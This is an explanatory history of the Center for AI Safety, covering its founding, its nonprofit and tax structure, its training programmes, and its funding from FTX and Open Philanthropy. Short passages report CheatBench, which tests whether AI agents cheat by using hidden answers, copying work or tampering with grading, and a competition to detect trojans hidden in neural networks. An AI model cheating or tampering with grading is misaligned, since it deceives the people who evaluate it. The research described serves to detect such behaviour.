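# The Center for AI Safety: founding, funding and organizational structure

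## What the Center for AI Safety is and how US nonprofits are organized

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a San Francisco nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher with a doctorate from UC Berkeley, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022 and still directs it. CAIS says on its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, that its mission is to reduce the risks AI poses to society by conducting safety research, building up the field of safety researchers and advocating for safety standards. Its staff and funders usually shorten these to research, field-building and advocacy.

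Some of the research is conceptual, such as papers on how states might manage very powerful AI, and some is technical. CheatBench, a technical project from September 2026, measures how often AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) cheat when honest work is difficult. Its designers gave agents hard assignments in mathematics, coding and other areas, with opportunities to cheat by using a hidden answer, copying another agent's submission or tampering with the grading. They then checked the agents' actions for attempts to cheat. CAIS says in *Research Projects* that it does not pursue research that makes AI safer only by making it more capable in general.

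Field-building means bringing more people and resources into AI safety research through courses, fellowships, prizes and free computing. Safety research often requires large, recent models, which many researchers outside industry cannot afford to run. CAIS gives them free time on its Compute Cluster, which has 80 A100 GPUs, processors that Nvidia makes for AI work.

Advocacy covers advice to governments and campaigns aimed at the public. In May 2023 CAIS published a statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and more than 700 researchers and public figures have signed it. Advocacy overlaps with field-building, and CAIS lists the same statement as a past field-building project in *Field Building Projects*. CAIS may also have started advocacy later than its other work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker backed mainly by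 the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made several early grants to CAIS. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022), a grant page from November 2022, mentions only technical research and field-building in its description of CAIS. The corresponding page from October 2023, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2023), also mentions advocacy. These one-sentence descriptions are weak evidence, though CAIS did publish the extinction statement between the two dates.

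### Charities and social welfare groups

Section 501(c) of the US tax code exempts roughly thirty kinds of organization from federal income tax. CAIS is a charity under paragraph 3, or a 501(c)(3). Its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a social welfare group under paragraph 4, or a 501(c)(4). These classifications determine what each may do in politics and what tax benefits its donors receive.

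A 501(c)(3) exists for charitable, scientific, educational or similar purposes, and none of its net earnings may go to private owners. According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), an overview for Congress, a charity may lobby only as an insubstantial part of its activities and may not take any part in a campaign for or against a candidate. If it breaks either rule, it can lose its exemption. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, either by approaching legislators or by urging the public to do so. Publishing nonpartisan research, testifying at a legislature's request, and discussing a broad social issue without taking up a particular bill generally don't count as lobbying. The 2023 extinction statement asked for no specific law, so it falls well within what a charity may do.

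Donors to a US charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income. CAIS's donation page, *Help us mitigate AI risks*, says US donors can do this "to the extent permitted by law". The page lists the recipient as the Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety, while the website's terms of use refer to Center for AI Safety, Inc. Both names belong to the same charity, so it is best to search for its records by tax number, 88-1751310.

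A 501(c)(4) exists to promote social welfare, a purpose that can overlap with a charity's. It may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves that purpose, and lobbying may be its only activity. It may also back candidates if campaigning is not its primary activity. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls itself a nonpartisan advocacy organization, and its priorities include US chip manufacturing and preventing the malicious use of AI. Donors to groups like the Action Fund generally cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*.

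The size of that benefit depends on the donor's tax rate. If a deduction is worth 30 cents on the dollar, a $1,000 gift to the charity costs the donor $700 after tax, while the same gift to the Action Fund costs the full $1,000. Private foundations have another reason to be wary of funding a lobbying group. A private foundation, which is a 501(c)(3) with few sources of money, owes a 20 percent tax on its lobbying spending, and the IRS may count a contribution to an organization that lobbies as lobbying by the foundation.

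Chung writes that an organization that could qualify under either paragraph will usually choose based on whether it cares more about deductible gifts or political activity. Its founders can have both by setting up two legal bodies. The charity raises deductible money for research and education, and the social welfare group lobbies with non-deductible donations. Founders also have a reason to set up the second body early, because a charity that loses its status through substantial lobbying or campaigning generally cannot convert itself into a 501(c)(4) afterwards. The arrangement is harder for outsiders to follow, since each body keeps its own accounts and files its own tax return.

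### Form 990

That return is Form 990, which most tax-exempt organizations, other than small ones, must file with the IRS every year. Both the IRS and the organization must make it available to the public. A nonprofit uses the form to report its revenue, expenses and net assets (what it owns minus what it owes). It also names its directors and officers, reports the pay of its highest-paid staff, and identifies related organizations, such as a lobbying arm. Separate schedules cover lobbying and dealings with insiders, such as a loan to a director.

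A nonprofit's revenue and expenses for a single year can be misleading. It may record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder commits it but spend the money slowly, showing a surplus that year and a deficit the next. Net assets better indicate how long the nonprofit could operate if donations stopped, although some of those assets may be restricted to particular projects.

Many readers get figures from these returns through websites that copy them, and the copies contain errors. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists the charity's total expenses for 2024 as zero, but the same page breaks down pay for eight people. The return itself is the safer source for important figures.

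The largest gap concerns donors. A nonprofit lists its substantial contributors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in the year, on an attachment called Schedule B. What happens to the names depends on the type of organization:

- A private foundation reports them to the IRS, and the public can see them.
- A public charity, which draws on a wider range of sources, reports them to the IRS but may remove them from the public copy. CAIS falls here, since it files the standard Form 990 and not the version for private foundations.
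- A 501(c)(4) such as the Action Fund reports the amounts alone. Under regulations in force since 2020 it keeps the names in its own records, where the IRS can ask to inspect them.

One small exception is that donor names in an organization's original application for exemption are public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. State regulators are not another source for donor names. California, where CAIS has its offices, used to require charities to file their unredacted donor lists with the state, but the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 2021.

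Other groups in AI politics use the privacy that the 501(c)(4) form allows. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* discusses Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley and the group's largest disclosed individual donor, told Transformer that using the structure to obscure some contributions "seems pretty standard".

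Foundations and charities that make grants report the recipients on their own returns, so a researcher can recover some of the missing names by collecting every entry that names CAIS. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile built from IRS filings for 2023 and 2024, lists nine grantmakers, the largest of which is Good Ventures Foundation. This method misses ordinary companies and people who give to CAIS directly, because they do not file such returns.

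Returns also arrive months after the year they cover. A nonprofit must file by the 15th day of the fifth month after its accounting year ends and can get an automatic six-month extension, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. For a nonprofit that uses the calendar year, the 2025 return was due in May 2026, or November 2026 with the extension, and the 2026 return is due a year later. On this timetable, no return yet covers 2026, when CAIS appointed its first president and announced a new institute in Washington. Outsiders have to rely on press releases, funders' pages and news reports for that year.

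### Kinds of grants and donor-advised funds

Funders' grant pages often list details that a Form 990 leaves out, such as who gave a grant, when, and for what purpose. Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant to CAIS was for general support, which the recipient may spend on any part of its work, including rent and salaries. An earmarked grant pays for a named project. CAIS received one in February 2023 for its Philosophy Fellowship, a research programme for philosophers working on AI safety. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023), the grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems hold up against inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

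An exit grant is the final grant from a funder that is ending its support, and it gives the recipient time to find other funding. Open Philanthropy used the term for its October 2023 grant to CAIS, which it expected to cover about one year of operations. An exit grant can also be general support, as this one was.

An earmark may constrain the recipient less than it appears to. If CAIS would have run the fellowship anyway, the grant frees an equal amount of its other money and works much like general support. If CAIS would never have run it without the grant, the funder has changed what the organization does. Readers can rarely tell from a grant page which of these happened. Funders can also influence an organization through general support, since they have usually reviewed its plans beforehand and can decline to renew.

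Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, paid the fellowship grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to Good Ventures' page on the grant. Someone who searches tax data only for Open Philanthropy can therefore miss money that it directed.

Donor-advised funds put another step between the giver and the recipient. Such a fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsoring organization. Federal law has defined these funds by three conditions since 2006, which the Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* quotes. The account is identified with a particular donor's contributions, the sponsor owns and controls it, and the donor has or can reasonably expect a say in how the sponsor invests or distributes the money.

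A donor moves cash, shares or other assets into the account, cannot take them back, and claims the tax deduction at once. NCFP's *What are donor-advised funds?* makes this point when it compares the account to a personal checking and savings account for philanthropy. Later, perhaps years later, the donor recommends a grant to an organization such as CAIS. The sponsor legally controls the assets and makes the payment, so the sponsor appears as the giver in tax records. The donor may not be named anywhere in public, although CAIS may well know who it was.

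Grantable lists two well-known sponsors of donor-advised funds among CAIS's funders, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. This suggests that some of the money came from individuals. It does not prove this for every grant, because a community foundation can also give from its own funds.

### The parts of the organization in late 2026

Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile drawn from tax data, gives 2023 as the year the Action Fund began. Its city is less certain. A CAIS job advertisement reposted on Jobera mentions a "sister organization in DC", but in September 2023 the Action Fund's principal place of business was in California. The newest part is the Frontier Security Institute, which CAIS announced in June 2026 in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). In *The Team*, the institute describes itself as an independently governed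 affiliate that CAIS funds.

| Part | What it is | Year | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 501(c)(3) charity for research, field-building and advocacy | 2022 | San Francisco |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) group for lobbying and policy advocacy | 2023 | Washington, D.C., by the job advertisement |
| Frontier Security Institute | Affiliate for work on AI and national security | 2026 | Washington, D.C. |

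## The founding in 2022

Dan Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate in computer science at UC Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song when CAIS began. He had earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago in 2018. Machine learning researchers already knew him for his benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. ImageNet-C measures how well image classifiers cope with blurred or otherwise degraded photographs. MATH is a set of hard mathematics problems. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law.

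Hendrycks also contributed GELU, a formula that artificial neurons use to turn inputs into an output, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Dan Hendrycks*. GPT-3 and most other leading models of the time used GELU. In *ML Safety*, a talk abstract from shortly after his doctorate, Hendrycks introduced himself as the director of CAIS and said his research was supported by a US National Science Foundation fellowship and the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship. Open Philanthropy therefore knew him as a researcher before it made its first large grant to CAIS.

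Oliver Zhang, the co-founder and managing director, had been organizing programmes for new researchers. He worked on hackathons and summer research programmes at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. He and Viktor Warlop also ran the first round of ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), which paired newcomers with an experienced researcher. This trial round, described in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (2021), had one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Each participant finished by explaining and expanding an existing piece of research, usually a forum post.

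Zhang was also involved in the second round, which had at least six mentors and included a summer in Berkeley, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022). Applications opened in April 2022, the month CAIS became a legal entity, so Zhang was working on both at once.

Some websites list a third founder, Andy Zou, but the evidence is poor. Zou studied under Song and Steinhardt at Berkeley and wrote several papers with Hendrycks, including the one that introduced MMLU, before starting a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Zou's website, *Andy Zou*, covers the degrees and papers but does not mention founding CAIS. One site that calls Zou a co-founder cites *Andy Zou*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, but the profile lists Zou's organization as Carnegie Mellon and does not mention CAIS. Cause IQ's personnel list for CAIS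 gives only Zhang the title of co-founder. Zou was most likely a close collaborator whom someone mistook for a founder.

### The case for safety as ordinary machine learning

Hendrycks had set out a research agenda before there was an organization to pursue it. In September 2021 he published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman. The paper divides the technical work into four problems, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* summarizes:

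- Robustness is the ability of a system to withstand hazards, such as unusual events or deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring means identifying hazards, for example by noticing that a model has gained an ability its developers did not expect.
- Alignment means steering a system, for example towards honesty.
- Systemic safety means reducing the hazards of deployment, including those that come from the people and institutions around a system.

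The paper has little of the language of extinction that CAIS later became known for. In a post a year later, in 2022, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had written for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post covered many of the same research areas as ways to prevent a catastrophe. Worry about catastrophe motivated the paper more than a reader might infer from its text.

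The post is part of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series Hendrycks wrote in 2022 with Thomas Woodside, who managed CAIS's first summer course. Hendrycks was using the series' name while still a student. *Pragmatic AI Safety with Dan Hendrycks*, a Georgia Tech notice for a talk, advertised "a pragmatic new roadmap for AI safety" and described him as a driving force in making safety an academic field.

Machine learning was progressing quickly, and Hendrycks and Woodside thought that if powerful systems might arrive soon, safety needed many more researchers fast. They also thought much of the existing safety work could not absorb them. Some of it was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the people doing it had not yet agreed on basic questions or methods, so newcomers had no standard problems to work on and depended heavily on personal guidance. Zhang's first MATS round, for example, could take only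 as many scholars as Hubinger had time for.

Machine learning had grown much faster than safety research, and Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety researchers to adopt its practices. A benchmark turns a vague worry into a task with a score. Researchers can then try a method, compare it with earlier ones and publish the result, whether or not they believe that AI could cause human extinction. Prizes give them a reason to try a new task before it has any prestige, workshops give them somewhere to present the results, and courses prepare students to join in. Hendrycks and Woodside meant all this to complement existing approaches, not replace them.

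The plan works best for problems people already know how to measure. Hendrycks acknowledged in a forum comment that it was easier to work on honesty or "proxy gaming" than on "value clarification". Proxy gaming occurs when a system scores well on a measure without achieving the goal it is meant to measure. Value clarification is harder to test because researchers would first have to decide what a good answer looks like. A field that grows through benchmarks may therefore neglect some of the questions its founders consider important.

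### The rule against raising general capabilities

Growth created another problem for the founders, because some safety research also makes AI more capable in general and so could bring dangerous systems closer. Hendrycks and Woodside called this side effect a capabilities externality and argued that such research does not scale safely to a broader community. A dozen researchers who slightly speed up AI while making it safer may do more good than harm, but thousands doing the same could use up the time that safety work needs. This reasoning led to the rule, which CAIS still applies, against making AI safer only by making it more capable.

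Suppose a researcher wants a language model to make fewer false statements. Training a larger model on more text would probably help, because the model would know more. But it would also get better at almost everything else, so under the rule this counts as capabilities research with a safety benefit. By contrast, a method that stops a model from asserting things that contradict its own internal knowledge could improve honesty while leaving the model's scores on general tests roughly unchanged.

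Many cases are less clear, because researchers often cannot foresee how others will use a result. Hendrycks's own early work includes two examples. GELU was used in some of the most capable models of its time and would be hard to defend under the rule. MMLU does not improve any model by itself, but it gives developers a score for general ability that they can try to raise. Companies also have a commercial reason to adopt safety methods that make their products more useful, so if CAIS follows the rule and avoids such methods, its work will appeal to them less.

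### Legal formation and early money

CAIS was formed in April 2022, according to Cause IQ, and its tax exemption as a charity dates from January 2023 in IRS records. Such a gap is normal, and the IRS generally treats a charity that applies within 27 months of its formation as exempt from its first day. CAIS filed an ordinary charity return for 2022, but the IRS did not receive it until 15 November 2023, so the public had no accounts for the founding year until CAIS was more than eighteen months old.

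CAIS received large sums during the gap. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX sent it money between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), and Open Philanthropy awarded its $5.16 million grant that November. New nonprofits often use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and holds gifts for them until they have their own exemption. The public record does not show whether CAIS had one.

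FTX's lawyers put its 2022 transfers at at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). With Open Philanthropy's grant, that makes at least $11.6 million. But CAIS reported only $6.7 million in contributions for the year, and its $5.9 million in assets at the end of December were also too small to hold both sums. A fiscal sponsor may have received part of the FTX money, or CAIS may have recorded part of one donor's money in a different year, but the summary figures are not detailed enough to show which.

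Hendrycks and Zhang do not appear to have explained publicly why they set up an independent nonprofit in San Francisco instead of a centre at a university. The choice is a little surprising because they wanted to make safety an academic subject and Zhang had already run programmes under Stanford's name. Speed may have been one reason. The organizers of the first summer course saw the need for it only a few weeks before they advertised it, and they planned to pay students from dozens of universities, which a university might have taken months to approve. San Francisco was also close to Berkeley, where Hendrycks had his collaborators, and to several leading AI companies. These reasons are guesses from the circumstances, and the founders may have had others.

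### ML Safety Scholars

The summer course, ML Safety Scholars, was the first large test of the plan to train newcomers. It was free, fully remote and meant mainly for undergraduates. Students spent two weeks on basic machine learning, using MIT's public lectures, and three weeks on deep learning (the study of neural networks with many layers), using material from the University of Michigan and New York University. They then spent three weeks on safety, with lectures by Hendrycks, and finished with a project. Each week covered about as much as three weeks of a university course, and the organizers told applicants to expect 30 to 40 hours of work a week.

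The money came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by FTX's founders, through an experiment called regranting. The fund gave more than 100 outside people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them propose grants. Its staff checked the proposals mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest and usually decided within 72 hours. The Future Fund (2022) reported a regrant of up to $490,000 for the course, to teach up to 100 students for nine weeks. At the advertised stipend of $4,500 each, 100 students would have received $450,000 of this, leaving $40,000 for everything else.

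Woodside (2022) reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students had graduated and 41 had dropped out by the end. The course ran a week longer than planned. Some students had assumed the stated hours were exaggerated, others had family or health problems, and eight of those who left had plagiarized. Women were significantly more likely to drop out than men. Woodside thought the organizers should have been clearer about the workload and followed up more actively with students who fell behind.

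Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the course had made them consider AI safety more important, and one said less important. Woodside pointed out that the survey left out everyone who had quit. Ninety percent of graduates had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, so the course seems to have trained people who were already interested more than it found new ones. That is useful but falls short of bringing safety to the wider machine learning field. The deep learning material was also so demanding that students spent about two weeks on safety, by Woodside's estimate, instead of three.

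CAIS did not repeat the full programme in 2023 but kept the safety lectures, which Hendrycks had been preparing anyway because he found *Unsolved Problems* too dense for newcomers. Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang (2022), in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, released them free to anyone with a background in machine learning. They argued that new researchers make little progress with only a list of posts and papers to read. A later online version of the course took much less time, paid a much smaller stipend and required students to know machine learning already.

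### Competitions, a workshop and a call for philosophers

The Trojan Detection Competition followed the benchmark idea most closely. A trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a neural network suddenly change its behaviour under conditions its users don't know. Competitors had to work out whether a network contained one. The Future Fund provided $50,000 for prizes, and 70 teams sent in more than 1,200 entries, according to Cause IQ. The number of entries is good evidence that a prize can get researchers to work on a safety task, but it doesn't measure how many of them stayed with the subject afterwards.

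CAIS also held the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS that year. It drew more than 140 papers and hundreds of attendees. Researchers got more academic credit for a workshop paper at a major conference than for a forum post, so the workshop suited the founders' aim of making safety a normal specialty.

Other prizes were for material aimed at a wider audience. In one 2022 contest, Zhang and colleagues offered $20,000 for short, persuasive arguments about AI safety that they could use with policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. That August, Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang offered another $20,000 for explanations that the public could understand, with up to $2,000 for each winner (*$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials*, 2022). Suggested subjects included power-seeking AI and "enfeeblement", in which people depend on AI so heavily that they lose their own abilities.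 The founders were thus paying for public persuasion more than a year before Open Philanthropy's descriptions of CAIS mentioned advocacy.

Before the end of the year, CAIS also invited philosophers to apply for its first Philosophy Fellowship. It wanted them to criticize and extend conceptual work on AI safety, develop ideas that could guide technical research, and write papers for publication. This work was of practical use to CAIS, which emphasized benchmarks, because terms such as "honesty" and "power-seeking" have to be defined before they can be measured.

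The first tax filing shows five employees. It lists Hendrycks as president, with pay of $119,465, and Zhang as co-founder, with no pay. CAIS also had help from outside its staff. The summer course had about eight teaching assistants, judging by its office-hours schedule, so at least some were not on CAIS's payroll. Universities helped run the trojan competition.

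## The first large donors: FTX and Open Philanthropy, 2022 to 2023

The two largest known donors of CAIS's first two years both had ties to effective altruism. FTX, which Sam Bankman-Fried founded and ran, sent CAIS at least $6.5 million in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and its lawyers later asked CAIS to account for the money. Open Philanthropy awarded CAIS about $12.5 million between November 2022 and October 2023, when it ended its support without publishing a reason.

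### FTX's payments and the request for records

Bankman-Fried gave to causes connected with effective altruism, partly through the Future Fund, whose head, Nick Beckstead, later worked at CAIS. FTX's payments to CAIS began a month after the charity was formed. The Future Fund's money for ML Safety Scholars and for the trojan competition came to at most $540,000. Even if the $6.5 million includes all of that money, the purpose of more than 90 percent of the total does not seem to be public.

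On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, together with Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and more than a hundred related companies. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganize under a court's supervision while its creditors wait. A new chief executive, John J. Ray III, took charge of the estate, meaning everything the companies owned or could recover. Many of the creditors were customers whose deposits were missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

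On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena CAIS. Bloomberg Law reported that the estate wanted information about the payments and any contracts, as part of a wider investigation into assets that had left FTX before the bankruptcy. The estate told the court that it had already asked CAIS to provide this information voluntarily. The two sides spoke by telephone on 22 August 2023 and exchanged emails between 2 and 6 October. The estate then sent a formal request on 10 October and said that CAIS did not reply to it. In the filing, quoted by PYMNTS, the estate said CAIS had "rejected the Debtors' requests to voluntarily provide an accounting".

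This account comes from the estate. CAIS had not answered PYMNTS's request for comment by the time of publication, and it does not appear to have explained its refusal since. One ordinary explanation is that an organization expecting a lawsuit has little reason to give the other side its records before a court orders it to. An accounting would have shown the estate how much money arrived in total, which FTX company sent it and who received it afterwards. These details all matter in a clawback, a bankrupt company's legal claim to recover money it paid out before it failed.

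Two days before the CAIS motion, the estate sought records from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit with ties to effective altruism (Keely, 2023, *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11*). Like CAIS, CFAR resisted, and in November it asked the judge to throw out its subpoena (Lever, 2023, *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena*). A motion for a subpoena does not accuse the recipient of anything, but estates often use one to gather evidence for a claim.

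### How a clawback against a charity works

Bankruptcy law lets the estate undo some earlier payments and share the money among creditors, in order to treat them fairly. Otherwise, the owners of a failing company could give its remaining money to friends or favourite causes and leave customers with the losses.

A few days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Molly, wrote *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) for worried grantees. The post explained that the estate could bring two main kinds of claim, with different look-back periods.

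A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, which for FTX meant payments from about 11 August 2022. It stops a company that expects to fail from paying one creditor in full while the others get little. CAIS received FTX money until September, so some of it may fall within the 90 days. But a grant normally doesn't repay a debt, so a preference claim is a poor fit unless FTX was already obliged to pay. Molly thought the estate would probably ask recipients in this window to repay. A commenter under the post had heard from other lawyers that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both may have been right, since a letter requesting repayment costs little and the estate could send one without expecting to win.

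Federal law lets a bankrupt company's estate sue to recover fraudulent transfers made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and some state laws extend the period. All of FTX's known payments to CAIS fall well within two years. A transfer can count as fraudulent even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate can win by proving that the company made the payment to cheat its creditors, or that the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. The second ground, called constructive fraud, requires no proof of intent.

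Gifts are especially vulnerable to a claim of constructive fraud. Suppose an insolvent company spends $1 million on computers. Its creditors have lost the cash, but they can sell the computers. If the company gives the $1 million to a charity, the creditors have nothing to sell, however much good the charity does.

Under the US Bankruptcy Code, a recipient that took a payment in good faith may keep it only to the extent that it gave the bankrupt company value in exchange. CAIS could therefore have had to repay FTX's money even if it knew nothing about the fraud.

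Commenters on Molly's post disagreed about whether a grantee gives value. One doubted it because charitable work returns no money to the company, and money is what a bankruptcy court cares about. Another replied that courts usually presume a company's decisions to be rational, so FTX may have received something it valued, such as a better reputation. That argument would be awkward here, since FTX's reputation helped it attract the deposits that went missing. The Code protects some charitable gifts from claims of constructive fraud, but only gifts by individuals, so it would not protect money that came from an FTX company.

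The procedure for a claim usually runs as follows:

1. The estate's lawyers search the company's records for payments within the look-back period.
2. They often send the recipient a letter demanding the money, though they do not have to.
3. If the two sides can't agree, the estate files a complaint in the bankruptcy court. The recipient typically has 30 days to respond, according to the Delaware law firm Morris James (2024), and one that ignores the complaint will probably lose by default.
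4. The recipient argues its defences before the judge or negotiates a settlement.
5. If the estate wins, the recipient returns the money, sometimes with interest, and the estate adds it to what the creditors will share.

The estate can also pursue people who received the money from the charity, which in principle could include the students who earned stipends from ML Safety Scholars. Such small claims would cost more to bring than the estate could recover. Later recipients also have a defence if they gave value in good faith and did not know that the payment could be challenged.

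### Effective Ventures' settlement

The best comparison for CAIS is Effective Ventures, which was the legal home of several effective altruism projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. It consisted of a US charity and a UK charity. The US charity had received $22.54 million from FTX in 2022 and about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. According to forum commenters who read the court papers, the US charity agreed to return all of the 2022 money, and the FTX estate agreed to give up its claim to the older sums. Together the two charities paid $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

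One commenter thought the US charity had most likely concluded that it had no workable defence for the 2022 payments. The 2018 payments were easier to defend because they came more than four years before the bankruptcy, which may have put them beyond the reach of state law, and because the estate would have found it harder to prove that Alameda was already insolvent then. The commenter also thought it possible that Effective Ventures expected to do better in court but decided the publicity would be too damaging.

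CAIS was in a weaker bargaining position in one respect, because all of its known FTX money arrived within about six months of the bankruptcy and it had no older payments to bargain with. On the terms Effective Ventures accepted, CAIS would have returned the full $6.5 million or more. It reported $5.9 million in assets at the end of 2022, so it would have needed money from later donors to repay the whole sum.

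This shortage may also have helped CAIS, because an estate gains little by winning a judgment that a charity cannot pay. Effective Ventures, by contrast, said it had already secured the funding for its settlements and would not use new donations for them. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost, but Effective Ventures did not name the source in its reply.

### The outcome for CAIS

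There is no publicly known lawsuit against CAIS over the FTX money, or settlement with it, and it is unclear whether the judge granted the subpoena. The court docket is the place to check, but it had more than 19,000 entries by the time FTX put its reorganization plan to creditors, and reporters could easily have missed an agreement with a small nonprofit.

The estate's treatment of other charities makes it unlikely that it forgot about CAIS. According to Molly's account of a court-appointed examiner's May 2024 report on the FTX investigations, FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They pursued the largest first and judged that the smallest were not worth the expense. By the time of the report, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, an average of less than $1.4 million each. The payments to CAIS totaled more than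 four times that average.

The estate sued CFAR on 13 May 2024, also naming Lightcone Infrastructure and the FTX Foundation as defendants, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). It sought to recover roughly $5 million. That July, CFAR asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed", as Lever (2024) reported in *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*. CAIS and CFAR had faced requests for records in the same week, over similar sums, but CAIS is not known to have been sued.

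The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to bring claims, and it filed more than thirty suits within a few days in November 2024, shortly before the deadline. *Not just one bad apple*, by the cryptocurrency writer White, describes many of them. Several concerned recipients with links to effective altruism or AI, including SecureBio, a pandemic prevention group that had received $1.2 million, and Nonlinear, an organization that had moved into AI safety and had received about $570,000. In these complaints the estate argued that few of FTX's gifts had directly helped the needy and that the largest went to associates of FTX insiders. The article does not mention CAIS, but it does not list every suit.

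Molly wrote in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that recipients "should be safe" if the estate had not sued them by the deadline and they had not signed a tolling agreement, which extends the deadline, usually to allow time for talks. Negotiations alone would not have extended it.

CAIS may have repaid some or all of the money privately, as dozens of nonprofits did. It may have signed a tolling agreement, or the estate may have decided that the claim was not worth pursuing. A private settlement is perhaps the most likely explanation, because the estate was willing to sue over sums less than a tenth as large. But the estate did not pursue every claim to the end, and in July 2025 it agreed to dismiss six suits over about $28.75 million in political donations, according to Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*. If CAIS did repay several million dollars, its accounts should show some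 sign of the payment, although a tax return might not identify the recipient.

Some people in the effective altruism movement also thought that grantees should return the money voluntarily on ethical grounds, whatever the estate's chances in court, because FTX might have obtained it by fraud. The ethical case became less clear when FTX forecast in its plan that ordinary unsecured creditors would recover more than the full value of their claims. Money that a charity returned late in the process might then have gone towards government fines rather than to people who had lost their deposits. CAIS does not appear to have taken a public position on this.

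### Open Philanthropy's four grants

Open Philanthropy has published four grants to CAIS, all within twelve months.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy Fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for NeurIPS competitions |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant, for about one year of operational support |
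| **Total** | **$12,485,288** | |

General support, including the exit grant, made up about 89 percent of the total, so Open Philanthropy left most spending decisions to CAIS, at least formally.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the month FTX failed, but the grant may not have been a rescue. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, does not mention FTX. A funder also usually needs more than a couple of weeks to assess a request for $5 million, so the discussions may well have started while FTX still seemed healthy.

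Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote that month that the loss of FTX's money would force the organization to raise its standards for longtermist grants, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. These grants are meant to improve the long-run future, and a large part of them went to work on AI risk. With FTX gone, more projects were competing for less money. CAIS still received two more grants over the next five months, so it seems to have met the higher standard at first.

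Only the February 2023 grant included earmarked money, which was for prizes for competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. The conference had ended two months before the award date. The Future Fund had provided prize money for the trojan competition at that conference, so Open Philanthropy may have been replacing prizes that the Future Fund could no longer pay. Open Philanthropy does not say so, however, and CAIS had other prizes to fund at NeurIPS.

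Open Philanthropy listed advocacy alongside research and field-building when it described CAIS for the April 2023 grant. This moves the first mention of advocacy back from October to April, a month before CAIS published the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy may have written the description after the award, because funders often publish grant pages later. If the description does date from April, Open Philanthropy knew that CAIS was doing advocacy when it agreed to give another $4 million.

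### The exit grant

Neither Open Philanthropy's page for the October 2023 grant nor the Good Ventures foundation's entry, *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, gives a reason for Open Philanthropy's exit.

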